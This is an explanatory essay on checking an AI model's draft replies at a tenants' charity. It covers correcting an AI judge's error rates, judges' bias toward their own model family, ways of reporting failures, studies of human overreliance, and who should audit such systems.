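At the end, the participants rated how well the graders matched their own grades on a scale of 1 to 7, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 6. They had up to 40 minutes with the tool. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. If the researchers are right, an update to the charity's assistant could shift the advisers' standards again.

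Two of the nine graded some outputs before they chose any criteria, and both found this very useful. A third, who hadn't, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The charity's adviser could treat her first 20 or 30 grades as practice, write down the standard she has reached, and then grade the drafts she will use to test the judge. Afterwards she can regrade ten of them without looking at her earlier grades. If she contradicts herself on one draft in ten, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong about that often.

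### How certain is the corrected rate?

Suppose she has graded 100 drafts. Of the 20 she considered wrong, the judge marked 16 as wrong, and of the 80 she considered acceptable, it passed 76. This gives the rates used above, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. But with only 20 wrong drafts, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92.

Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the luck involved in which drafts the judge read. The variance of the corrected rate r is approximately:

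[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/a + r² × sens(1 − sens)/w] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share, n is the number of drafts the judge read, and a and w are the numbers of acceptable and wrong drafts the adviser graded. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With a small adjustment for low numbers, the charity's failure rate is plausibly between about 5% and 22%. If the adviser treated 0.80 and 0.95 as exact, she would get a range of 9% to 18%, which is far too narrow.

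Even if the judge read a million drafts, the range would still be about 6% to 20%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the adviser's 100 grades. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a weaker judge, narrowing the range to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human grades.

The charity may not need the judge. If the adviser had picked her 100 drafts at random, found 13 wrong and ignored the judge, the plausible range would have been about 8% to 21%. That is slightly narrower than the range she got using the judge, and much easier to calculate.

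Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough that adding its verdicts to a set of human grades gave a more precise estimate than those grades alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Whether a judge makes an estimate more precise therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

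### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. For the charity's judge, J is 0.75. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, and the closer J gets to 0, the more the formula magnifies any error in the two rates. J was low in Shankar and colleagues' own tests of EvalGen, where they used it to choose among graders written by GPT-4 for summaries of medical calls and for product descriptions. The chosen graders caught 33% of the bad summaries and 73% of the bad descriptions, but they also wrongly flagged 10% of the good summaries and 39% of the good descriptions, which gives J values of 0.23 and 0.34.

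Comparing two systems is even riskier, because a judge may be better at spotting one system's mistakes than the other's. Suppose the charity's supplier updates the assistant. The new version gets just as many drafts wrong, but its mistakes sound more plausible, so the judge catches only half of them and marks 11% of the drafts instead of 15%. If the charity corrects this figure with the old sensitivity of 0.80, the failure rate seems to have fallen from 13.3% to 8%, even though it hasn't changed.

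Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse the result of a real comparison. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was the more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. Fiedler then had two AI judges grade the answers and estimated the difference in several ways:

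| Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's raw totals | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with PPI++, separately for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The raw totals put the wrong model ahead, and the standard correction made the error worse. The 95% ranges for all four of these estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt them. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). In maths, where the two models were practically equal, the raw totals and the standard correction again put Qwen clearly ahead.

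PPI++, the method that at least found the right winner, starts with the failure rate from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust it. Say the adviser finds 13 failures in 100 random drafts. The judge marks 18 of those 100 as failures, but only 15% of the whole month's drafts. Her sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers her estimate from 13% to perhaps 11%. The less reliable the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless judge does little damage. But she has to grade new drafts for each system she wants to compare.

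Fiedler tested two small models on one benchmark and doesn't claim that comparisons usually go this badly wrong, but they can, and the totals alone wouldn't reveal it. Fiedler therefore wants anyone who publishes an AI judge's results to report whether and how the totals were corrected, how many human grades the correction used, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their ranges. Anyone comparing systems should also report how much J differs between them. If J is low or differs a lot, they should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the best result. A supplier that advertises "98% correct according to our AI judge" without this information gives the charity very little evidence of how well its tool works.

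### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge's error rates may differ between systems because it favours one system's writing style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises the early research on AI judges, which found that they often agreed with people but were biased towards long answers, their own answers and, when comparing two answers, the one in a particular position.

A strong model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best, which makes it difficult to measure how much a judge favours itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent reference judgements of the same answers, and finds that writing style is one influence on the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality, and finds that judges from the Claude and GPT families still tended to give higher scores to other models from their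 own family, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality justified.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than a panel of other judges did, even when authorship was hidden. A judge from the Qwen family put its own answer first less than 1% of the time but still ranked it higher than the panel did. Giving judges a detailed marking scheme doesn't seem to solve the problem, and the bias was no weaker without one.

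*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a different result with material that has no writing style. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges didn't know who had picked a set, they didn't favour their own. But labels strongly influenced their scores, which were higher for sets labelled as their own and lower for sets labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

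The two results are compatible if judges prefer prose that resembles their own even when they don't recognise it as theirs. For the charity, this means hiding the assistant's name from the judge, which is easy, and not relying on a judge from the same model family as one of the two products being compared.

If the charity has only one assistant to monitor, using a judge related to it is less of a worry. *AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model as both assistant and judge, as long as the judge makes a narrow pass-or-fail decision and its verdicts match human grades. If the judge is too lenient toward a related assistant, the adviser's check will show low sensitivity.

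She can plant mistakes again to test whether the judge favors long answers. She adds two polite but empty paragraphs to a wrong draft and sees whether the judge now passes it. Confident wording may also sway a judge, as it swayed people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. To test this, she can take a wrong draft full of "probably" and "it may be", remove those words, and run the judge again.

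### Checking reasons instead of scores

An adviser who has no time to grade 100 drafts can at least look at why the judge decided as it did. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to make this easier. The AI judge picks out the passages that matter for a criterion, describes what each one does, and rates it as good or bad, instead of giving the whole text a score. A map then groups similar passages from many texts, so a user can see whether the judge treated them alike.

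Ten people with experience of language models tried the tool and a version that left out the passages, giving only an overall score and explanation for each text. They used one version for horror stories and the other for advertisements, and had 15 minutes with each to look for problems. They found an average of 3.40 problems in the judge's verdicts with the passages, 48% more than the 2.30 they found without them. One participant didn't trust the judge more but said "it is easier to verify my trust." When they saw only overall scores and explanations, some participants accepted the scores without looking carefully, while others ignored them and read the texts themselves.

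They didn't find more problems in the stories and advertisements themselves, but they were more confident that they could act on the ones they found (5.10 against 3.00 on a scale of 1 to 7). The tool didn't clearly help them correct the judge. For advertisements, the corrections worked in 77% of test cases with the tool and 73% with overall scores, but for horror stories they worked in only 25% with the tool and 38% with overall scores. Only five people did each task with each version, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

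Some participants felt they lost sight of the text as a whole. This could be a serious drawback for the charity, because if a draft leaves out the tenant's deadline, the judge has no passage to highlight.

### Good enough for triage?

A judge can be useful even when its total is wrong. The 60 drafts that the charity's judge marked contain about 43 failures, whereas 60 random drafts would contain about 8. An adviser with three hours for checking should therefore read the marked ones. Reading the 17 false alarms takes her less than an hour, and they do no harm because she decides about each draft herself. She can benefit from the judge without knowing its exact error rates.

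*AI Evals* likewise suggests first using automatic tests to find traces worth reading. Seven of the ten participants in the study by Kim and colleagues did this unprompted. They used the scores to decide which texts to open, often those with 0% or 100%, even if they didn't understand how a text got its score.

The totals are much weaker evidence because they can change a great deal with the judge's settings, as CLEAR's did. A sudden jump is still worth investigating. If the judge starts marking 30% of the drafts instead of 15%, the adviser should find out whether the assistant, the enquiries or the judge has changed. But a fall from 15% to 11% is not a reason to renew the supplier's contract.

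Triage also has a weakness, because nobody reads the 340 drafts the judge passed. To address this and estimate the total number of failures, the charity's adviser can read all 60 marked drafts and a random 50 of the others. Suppose she finds 43 failures among the marked drafts and 2 among the 50. Two in 50 is 4%, or about 14 of the 340, so she estimates 57 failures in all. Since 2 in 50 is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 13%, the true number could be between 47 and 89. This estimate doesn't depend on the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or on whether they have changed since last month. The reading takes her five and a half hours at three minutes a draft, and in that time she also finds most of the drafts that need correcting.

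## What should a report tell its reader?

The charity's adviser read the drafts that the AI judge had marked and a random sample of the rest. From these, she estimated that 57 of the month's 400 drafts were wrong, with a plausible range of 47 to 89. Her colleagues have only a few minutes to read her report, so she has to choose what to include.

She has seen 45 of these failures herself. In this invented example, each of the 45 drafts has one failure:

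| Failure pattern | Drafts | What it can cost the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the charity's phone number | 22 | A minute to look it up |
| Gives a lodger the notice period for ordinary tenants | 18 | Weeks of notice the lodger counts on but doesn't have |
| Leaves out a deadline or a court hearing | 5 | Possibly the home |

Forty of the month's enquiries came from lodgers. She checked the 16 lodger drafts that weren't in her sample and found nothing wrong with them, so she knows the assistant got 18 of the 40 wrong.

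### Does it help to know where a system fails?

A good report should reduce overreliance without causing *underreliance*, which means rejecting outputs that are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that researchers often measure the two separately. Measuring both helps show whether people have become better at choosing which outputs to reject or are just using the assistant less. If a report alarmed the advisers so much that they threw away half of all drafts at random, they would lose about 172 good drafts to remove about 28 wrong ones. If they rewrote only the 40 lodger drafts, they would lose 22 good drafts to remove 18 wrong ones.

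*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether short statements about an AI's weak spots help people in this way. The study recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked without AI, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a statement such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" whenever an item belonged to a weak spot.

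The researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak spot, and one of the five in the other. Its accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30), although the researchers had told people it was 90%.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the statements did better than people without AI, but overall they didn't do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answers. The statements helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the statements did significantly better, so the statements reduced overreliance here.

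With the fake reviews, the statements made no significant difference in the weak spots, and the researchers suspect that people didn't know how to use them. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak spots and accepted it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 right. On average, participants did worse than if they had accepted every answer. With the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time on their own, so they had little room to improve.

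Cabrera and colleagues also believe that the statements made people rely more on the AI for items that had no statement, where the AI was usually right. However, they report no significant difference from the AI-only group on those items. If the effect is real, a report that names only the lodgers might make the charity's advisers less careful with other tenants' drafts, including those that leave out a court hearing.

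#### Stating the overall accuracy

Readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure which answers to doubt, and the figure's effect on their trust is unpredictable. In experiments with fake reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that stating the machine's accuracy raised people's trust in its predictions even when the figure was 50%, no better than chance. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, trust was almost the same as with no figure. This is a reason to write "wrong on 57 of 400 drafts" instead of "86% accurate". A later study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

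In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users' trust depended more on a model's accuracy than on how faithfully its explanations reflected its workings. But accuracy can only affect trust this way if people can tell when the model is wrong, which is hard with a fluent language model.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful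 one 48%.

Feedback therefore protected people from a model that was always wrong, but it did much less to help them recognise a single wrong answer. In the first experiment, when a model that had been right four times argued for a false answer, participants' confidence shifted towards its position by an estimated 46.1. The shift was about the same (45.3) for everyone whose model had been right four times. It was smaller (29.9) after two right and two wrong answers, but across the experiments there was only limited evidence that true claims persuaded people more than false ones. A mixed record mainly made people use the advice less. A monthly accuracy figure may well have the same effect, since it also describes the system's record and not the draft on the screen.

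#### Teaching people the failure patterns

A report could instead teach its readers to recognise when a system tends to fail. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested such lessons with GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. People who could see the model's answers got about 75% right, with or without the lesson.

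In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue that the experiment measured the wrong thing, because someone may learn that the model is bad at a subject and still use it if they don't know the answer either. They reused the questions and lessons but asked 20 people, before and after the lesson, whether they would use the AI for each question. Afterward, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where it would fail.

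The results varied widely by subject. For elementary maths, the share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92%, but for questions about moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. It also fell in three other subjects. The researchers think that people applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. "Lodgers" could cause the same confusion in the charity's report, because tenants rarely use the word. "Anyone whose landlord lives in the same property" would be easier to apply.

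The study has other limitations. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group repeated them without a lesson. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% even on questions that fitted none of the failure patterns, so part of the gain may reflect a general change in how willing people were to use the AI. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried the study with online workers but, even after rewriting the instructions, trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

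### One score or a breakdown

A single score is quick to read and easy to compare from month to month, as long as the grader stays the same. It can also support a simple rule, such as switching the assistant off if the score falls below a set level.

But a score can improve while the serious failures remain. If the supplier added the phone number to every draft automatically, the charity's estimate would fall from 57 wrong drafts to about 35 and the score would rise from 86% to 91%, even though the lodger drafts would be just as bad.

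A combined score also doesn't show which part of a system to fix, a problem that *RAGTrace* (2025) raises about systems that search documents before they answer. Suppose the charity multiplies a score for the search by a score for the writing. The result is 0.72 whether the search scores 0.9 and the writing 0.8, or the other way round. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves that if a system has two or more stages, no single score that changes smoothly with their quality can show how good each stage is. A team needs at least as many scores as stages, just as it takes two coordinates to locate a point on a map, and having several scores doesn't help if they all measure nearly the same thing.

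Guo also tested this on 500 questions, using a common score that is supposed to measure whether an answer sticks to its sources. The score was 0.88 with good documents and a strong model. It fell to 0.71 when Guo replaced the best document and to 0.74 when Guo used a weaker model to write the answers. A user who saw a score in the low 0.70s couldn't tell whether the documents or the model had caused it.

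#### Two small studies of separate scores

The thesis reports two studies of whether separate scores help practitioners find out what is wrong. Guo planted two failures in a system. Some of its information was out of date, and some of its answers made claims that the documents didn't support. Participants then read an evaluation report, and Guo counted a diagnosis as correct only if it identified both failures.

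| Study | What participants saw | People | Correct diagnosis | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Combined scores | 24 | 12.5% | 2.7% to 32.4% |
| First | Separate scores | The same 24 | 87.5% | 67.6% to 97.3% |
| Second | Combined scores | 11 | 27.3% | 6.0% to 61.0% |
| Second | Separate scores | 11 | 81.8% | 48.2% to 97.7% |
| Second | No scores | 10 | 40.0% | 12.2% to 73.8% |

When they saw combined scores, three quarters of the participants in the first study wanted to start by fixing the model that writes the answers. But everyone saw the combined scores first, so they may have done better with the separate scores partly because they had already thought about the system.

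The second study avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random, but the groups are tiny. The thesis gives p = 0.012 for the difference between combined and separate scores, using Fisher's exact test. A two-sided version of that test on the same counts (3 of 11 against 9 of 11) gives about 0.03, which would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Guo set to allow for three comparisons. People with combined scores also did worse than people with no scores, but with so few participants this could easily be chance.

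The planted failures probably made the task easier too, because each one affected a different part of the system and the separate scores covered those parts. A real month can contain a failure that no score covers. The studies therefore support using separate scores to locate the kinds of failure a team already measures.

#### How far to break the results down

A team can also divide its results by type of case. *Overcoming the "Impracticality" of RAG* (2026) reports overall accuracy alongside accuracy on questions that are especially difficult in one respect, so readers can see which kind of difficulty limits the system's accuracy. For the charity, dividing results by type of tenant would be more useful.

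Each time the results are split further, each row has fewer cases. If the charity had four enquiries from houseboat tenants and one draft was wrong, its table would show a failure rate of 25%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 70%. Printing "1 of 4" makes this uncertainty much more obvious than printing "25%".

Readers may still respond differently to a stated range. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings, found that different ways of presenting uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly. The charity should ask a few advisers what they think "47 to 89" means before putting such ranges in every report.

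### Frequency or severity

If the adviser ranks the failures by frequency, the missing phone number comes first. If she ranks them by severity, it comes last.

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching to users:

coverage = failures that fit the pattern / all failures

error ratio = failures that fit the pattern / correct outputs that fit the pattern

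For lodgers, the coverage is 18/57, or about 32%, and the error ratio is 18/22, or about 0.82. Readers need both measures, because a very broad pattern covers every error. "Any enquiry" has a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 57/343, or about 0.17, and a warning about it would be useless. In their own analysis, the researchers used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong output in three. They add that a lower ratio may justify a warning in a field like medicine.

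Many failures may not fit any such pattern. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 reached the minimum for a pattern on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o reached it on only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A report that lists patterns should also give the number of failures outside them, or readers may assume everything else is safe.

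Neither measure accounts for harm, but reliability engineering offers a way to add it. Engineers use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to list the ways a system can fail and, for each failure, its cause and effects and how to detect and prevent it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI and calls for standard categories of failure with classes of severity. It is a perspective paper and doesn't settle whether such classes help a report's readers make better decisions.

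In a common form of FMEA, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The product has the same problem as other single scores. A missed hearing rated 9 for severity and 2 for frequency gets the same score as a missing phone number rated 2 for severity and 9 for frequency, if both are equally hard to detect.

The charity can avoid this by sorting failures into classes and counting each class separately. It might use three: failures that could lead to the tenant losing a home or money, wrong or missing information that is easy to put right, and mistakes of style. The advisers should agree on the classes before they read any drafts. Otherwise, someone who has just found a dramatic failure may invent a class for it.

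Listing failures by severity doesn't prevent the charity from making the easiest repair first. This matters because small annoyances add up, which is the strongest argument for listing failures by frequency instead. The twenty-two missing phone numbers, for example, waste time every month and are easy to fix.

### Typical or worst examples

An adviser can't tell from a count of 18 what a wrong lodger draft looks like. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, a research agenda for data visualisation, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) suggest galleries of failure cases to help people see systematic mistakes. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that showing where a failure comes from is harder.

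Their experience with another gallery suggests many people might not look at it. One of their medical systems predicts how a cancer patient will respond to treatment and shows the most similar earlier patients. The people who helped build the system loved this feature, but broader audiences didn't use it or see its value. The researchers conclude that people who already trust a system won't go looking for reasons to doubt it. So an adviser is more likely to see two examples printed in the report than twenty behind a link.

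Examples can also distort a reader's sense of how common a failure is. People judge frequency partly by how easily cases come to mind, and a tenant who lost her home because of a missed hearing is much easier to remember than a missing phone number. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise note that people can give too much weight to striking experiences when they update their beliefs. If the report showed all five drafts that left out a date, a reader might think this happens constantly, although the adviser found only those five among the month's 400. Merely drawing attention to a system's mistakes might have a similar effect. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that asking people for feedback lowered both their trust and their impression of the model's accuracy.

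Choosing examples at random solves this problem but can leave out the kind of failure that could do the most harm. If the adviser picked five of her 45 failures at random, there would be a 54% chance that none involved a missed deadline or hearing, yet the report would still look representative.

She can instead choose one example at random from each pattern and print the pattern's count beside it. If she adds the worst case, she should label it as the worst. A similar draft that was right would also help. For example, if an enquiry used the word "lodger" and the lodger got the correct notice period, readers might see that the assistant fails mainly when a tenant only mentions "the family downstairs". Readers also need somewhere to add their own cases. The designers who tried fAIlureNotes all wrote down ideas once they had a board for collecting failures.

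### Symptom or cause

The adviser can be certain about a symptom, such as a wrong notice period in 18 drafts, but she is usually less certain about its cause. A wrong guess can waste days of the supplier's time. However, if she reports only symptoms, the supplier has to look for the cause without any leads.

Some scores can narrow the cause down. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists combinations of four scores for a system that searches documents, with a likely diagnosis for each. In simplified form, the charity could use the same logic:

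| Did the search find what was needed? | Does the draft stick to those passages? | Does it answer the question? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | The leaflets and the search |
| Yes | No | Any | Claims the model made up |
| Yes | Yes | No | The instructions |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No problem found |

The last row shows the limits of this method, because a draft that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet would pass all three checks.

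A likely cause is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a tool that assigns each failure a probable cause and then lets users change part of the process to see whether the result changes. The adviser can do a simple version of this test by pasting the lodger leaflet into some of the enquiries that failed. In her report, she should state whether she has tested a cause or only suspects it, and she can leave the cause blank when she has no idea.

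### Findings only or a recommended action

The experiment with fake reviews is a good reason for a report to recommend an action. People knew that the AI was usually wrong about certain reviews, but this didn't help them. Cabrera and colleagues had aimed for descriptions that were actionable, simple and limited to significant problems. They consider a description actionable if it helps people decide whether and how to override the AI.

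A recommendation has to suit the person who will follow it. Stringham and colleagues describe turning each failure pattern into a rule, such as not using the model for a certain kind of equation. They admit that this doesn't help people who can't solve the equation themselves. Similarly, the charity could tell its advisers to write all replies to lodgers from scratch, but a new volunteer might do that worse than the assistant. It would help her more to be told to paste in the lodger leaflet and compare the notice period.

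A report could also give only its findings, because a recommendation can be wrong even when the findings are right, especially if the cause is uncertain. Busy readers may follow the recommendation without looking at the evidence, and experienced advisers may know a better solution. The report can address these concerns by putting the finding and the recommendation in separate sentences and giving a date for checking whether the action worked. If lodger drafts are still wrong after a month of pasting in leaflets, the charity can drop the recommendation without doubting the original count.

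### Compared with working without AI

An estimate of 57 wrong drafts doesn't show whether the charity should keep the assistant, because the advisers make mistakes too. Suppose they would get 368 of the 400 replies right if they wrote them all themselves. Sending every draft unchanged would give 343 right replies, while having advisers correct the drafts first gives 376.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the combined result with the better of two simple policies: always following the human or always following the AI. Here the better policy gets 368 replies right, so working together adds eight. Comparing with the assistant alone is less strict and would show a gain of 33. The time saved may matter more. If a reply takes 12 minutes to write and a draft takes 5 minutes to correct, the assistant saves the charity about 47 hours a month.

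This comparison is necessary. For the satellite images in the 2023 experiment, for example, a report that gave only the AI's accuracy would not have shown that people were already better without it.

But the comparison takes work, since advisers have to write some replies without seeing the drafts, and someone has to grade them blind. The charity doesn't need it every month, because absolute counts are enough to decide which drafts to check and what the supplier should fix, and a missed hearing is just as bad for the tenant even if humans also miss some. A comparison is worth the effort before the charity buys the assistant, renews the contract or starts using the assistant for a new kind of enquiry.

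### When the tool finds nothing

"No problems found" can mean that someone looked carefully and found nothing, that the sample was too small to find much, or that nobody looked. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it includes a definition of failure, the conditions under which the system operates and the evidence. They also argue that a count of incidents can't be read as a rate unless people know how much the system was used. For example, a month without complaints means little if the assistant wrote only six drafts.

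After a clean sample of 30 drafts, which still allows a failure rate of up to about 10%, the charity could write:

> We read 30 randomly chosen September drafts to tenants who don't live with their landlord. We looked for wrong notice periods and found none. Up to about one in ten such drafts could still have a wrong notice period. None of the 30 tenants lived on a houseboat. The supplier changed the assistant on 2 October, so we need to check again.

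Evidence about an AI system can go out of date. Pan and colleagues consider it valid only while conditions remain materially the same, and they want teams to retest whatever a new model, instruction or tool may have affected. A report should therefore give the dates of the drafts and, if the supplier reveals it, the version of the system.

### Two reports from the same findings

The shortest possible version of the charity's September report has one line:

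> The assistant scored 86 out of 100 in September.

A fuller version still fits on one page:

> About 57 of the assistant's 400 September drafts were wrong (plausible range 47 to 89). An adviser read 126 drafts and found 45 of these failures. Two kinds of mistake could make a tenant lose a home or money. The first was a wrong notice period for lodgers, which appeared in 18 of 40 drafts. Typically, a man wrote that "the family downstairs" wanted him out, and the draft told him he had two months, which applies only to tenants with a home to themselves. The second was a missing deadline or court hearing, which we found in 5 drafts. In the worst case, a tenant asked about his deposit and mentioned a hearing on the 14th, but the draft didn't mention it. Another 22 drafts lacked a phone number, which is easy to put right. The notice periods are probably wrong because the search doesn't find the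 lodger leaflet. When we pasted it into ten failed enquiries, nine of the new drafts were right. We don't know why dates go missing. We are asking advisers to paste in the leaflet and check the notice period whenever the landlord lives in the same property, and to compare every draft with the email for dates. We have asked the supplier to repair the search and add the phone number automatically, and we will count again on 1 November. We had no enquiries from houseboat tenants, and we don't know how many mistakes we would make without the assistant.

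The two versions support different decisions:

| Decision | Score only | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Should someone investigate this month? | Yes, if earlier scores came from the same grader and method | Yes |
| Does the assistant meet a minimum of 85? | It seems to | Uncertain, because the range runs from about 78 to 88 |
| Which drafts need extra care on Monday? | No help | Drafts to lodgers, and any reply to an email with a date |
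| What should the supplier repair first? | No help | The search for the lodger leaflet |
| Did October's repair work? | Only if the total changes clearly | Yes, by counting lodger drafts again |
| Should the charity renew the contract? | No | Not yet, because it lacks a comparison with working without AI |

The second row shows that a single score can mislead even in the decision it suits best. With a minimum of 85, a director who saw only the 86 would keep the assistant running. *AI Assurance* recommends a minimum for each score, so that a system that makes unsupported claims can't pass by doing well elsewhere. The charity could require that no more than one lodger draft in twenty is wrong, whatever the total score.

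The fuller report takes longer to write and to read, and advisers may ignore it if it arrives every week with only small changes. The charity could send the full page once a month, and a single sentence in between if something urgent comes up.

It can also test the report on its own staff. Before reading it, three advisers look at the same 20 enquiries, ten of them from lodgers, and mark the ones where they would check the notice period with extra care. A week later, after reading the report, they do the same with 20 new enquiries. If they now mark most of the lodgers and few of the others, the report has helped them choose where to take extra care. If they mark all 20, it has only made them more suspicious, and the adviser should rewrite the description of the pattern.

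## Who should run the tool, and who should see its findings?

In September, an adviser at the charity read the drafts, counted the failures and decided what to tell her colleagues. The supplier, the charity's director or an outside auditor could have run the same check. Each would have seen different records and had different reasons to hope for a good result.

| Who runs the tool | Access to data | Independence | Cost | Power to fix a failure |
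|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or supplier | Technical records, often from many customers, but little about what a user needed | Low, because it sells the system | Low per customer | Can change the model, the search or the instructions |
| Employer | Its own traces and what later happened to its clients | Has no stake in the supplier's sales, but may want to defend its purchase | Staff time and software | Can change leaflets and procedures, complain or cancel |
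| User | Her own traces and her knowledge of the case | Has nothing to sell, but is partly judging her own work | Her time, often unpaid | Can correct a draft or change how she asks |
| Outside body | Whatever others share or it can collect itself | High, if neither side controls its pay or its conclusions | High | Can publish or complain, but not repair |

Who should run the tool depends on what decision the findings will inform. The charity can rely on an adviser's own check to choose which drafts need care on Monday, but it needs evidence that doesn't come only from the supplier before it renews the contract.

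### The developer's own tool

A supplier can build one tool for all its customers. If that takes 400 hours and twenty charities share the tool, the work comes to 20 hours per charity, whereas a charity that built its own would need all 400. The supplier can also rerun a failed enquiry in a safe copy of the system, look for the same failure elsewhere and repair it for everyone. Users may need almost no setup, as with Claude Code's /insights command.

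The supplier still depends on its customers for information. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless the organisations that deploy them collect and share this information. The charity's supplier, for example, may not know that "the family downstairs" are a tenant's landlords.

The supplier also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose a contract if the report shows many failures. It can make the results look better without falsifying anything, by choosing a lenient definition of failure, leaving out abandoned conversations, or describing a fault as something the user should solve by writing clearer requests. The first figures for Epic's sepsis alert, for example, depended on Epic's own definition of sepsis.

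A conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong. For example, Epic's figures for its revised model held up when outsiders tested it. If the supplier's tool reports a failure, the charity has good reason to believe it, since the supplier gains little by inventing one. If it reports none, however, the charity should ask for the traces, the criteria and the individual verdicts, and check a random sample itself.

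Employers can deceive themselves too. A director who recommended the assistant may not welcome evidence that the recommendation was a mistake. Participants in the workshops that informed Rao and colleagues' report asked how anyone could trust organisations to monitor their own compliance when compliance failures are so common.

### What outside auditors lack

An outside auditor can avoid these conflicts but may have trouble getting data or persuading anyone to act. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied the resources available to such auditors in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They collected 390 AI auditing tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They use *accountability* to mean that those responsible for a system face judgement and consequences for what it does.

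The researchers sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they support. They counted 184 for setting standards, but they use "tool" broadly, and 75 of these are statements of principles or similar documents. They found 116 for analysing performance, but only 43 for discovering harms, 13 for campaigning for change and 2 for communicating results. Auditors therefore have many tools for measuring a failure but few for getting someone to fix it.

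The researchers cite an earlier survey of auditors that found the same gap. More than 65% of respondents said the audited organisation had not committed to addressing problems within a set time. The charity could write such a commitment into its contract, for example by requiring the supplier to respond within five working days to any failure that could lead to a tenant losing her home.

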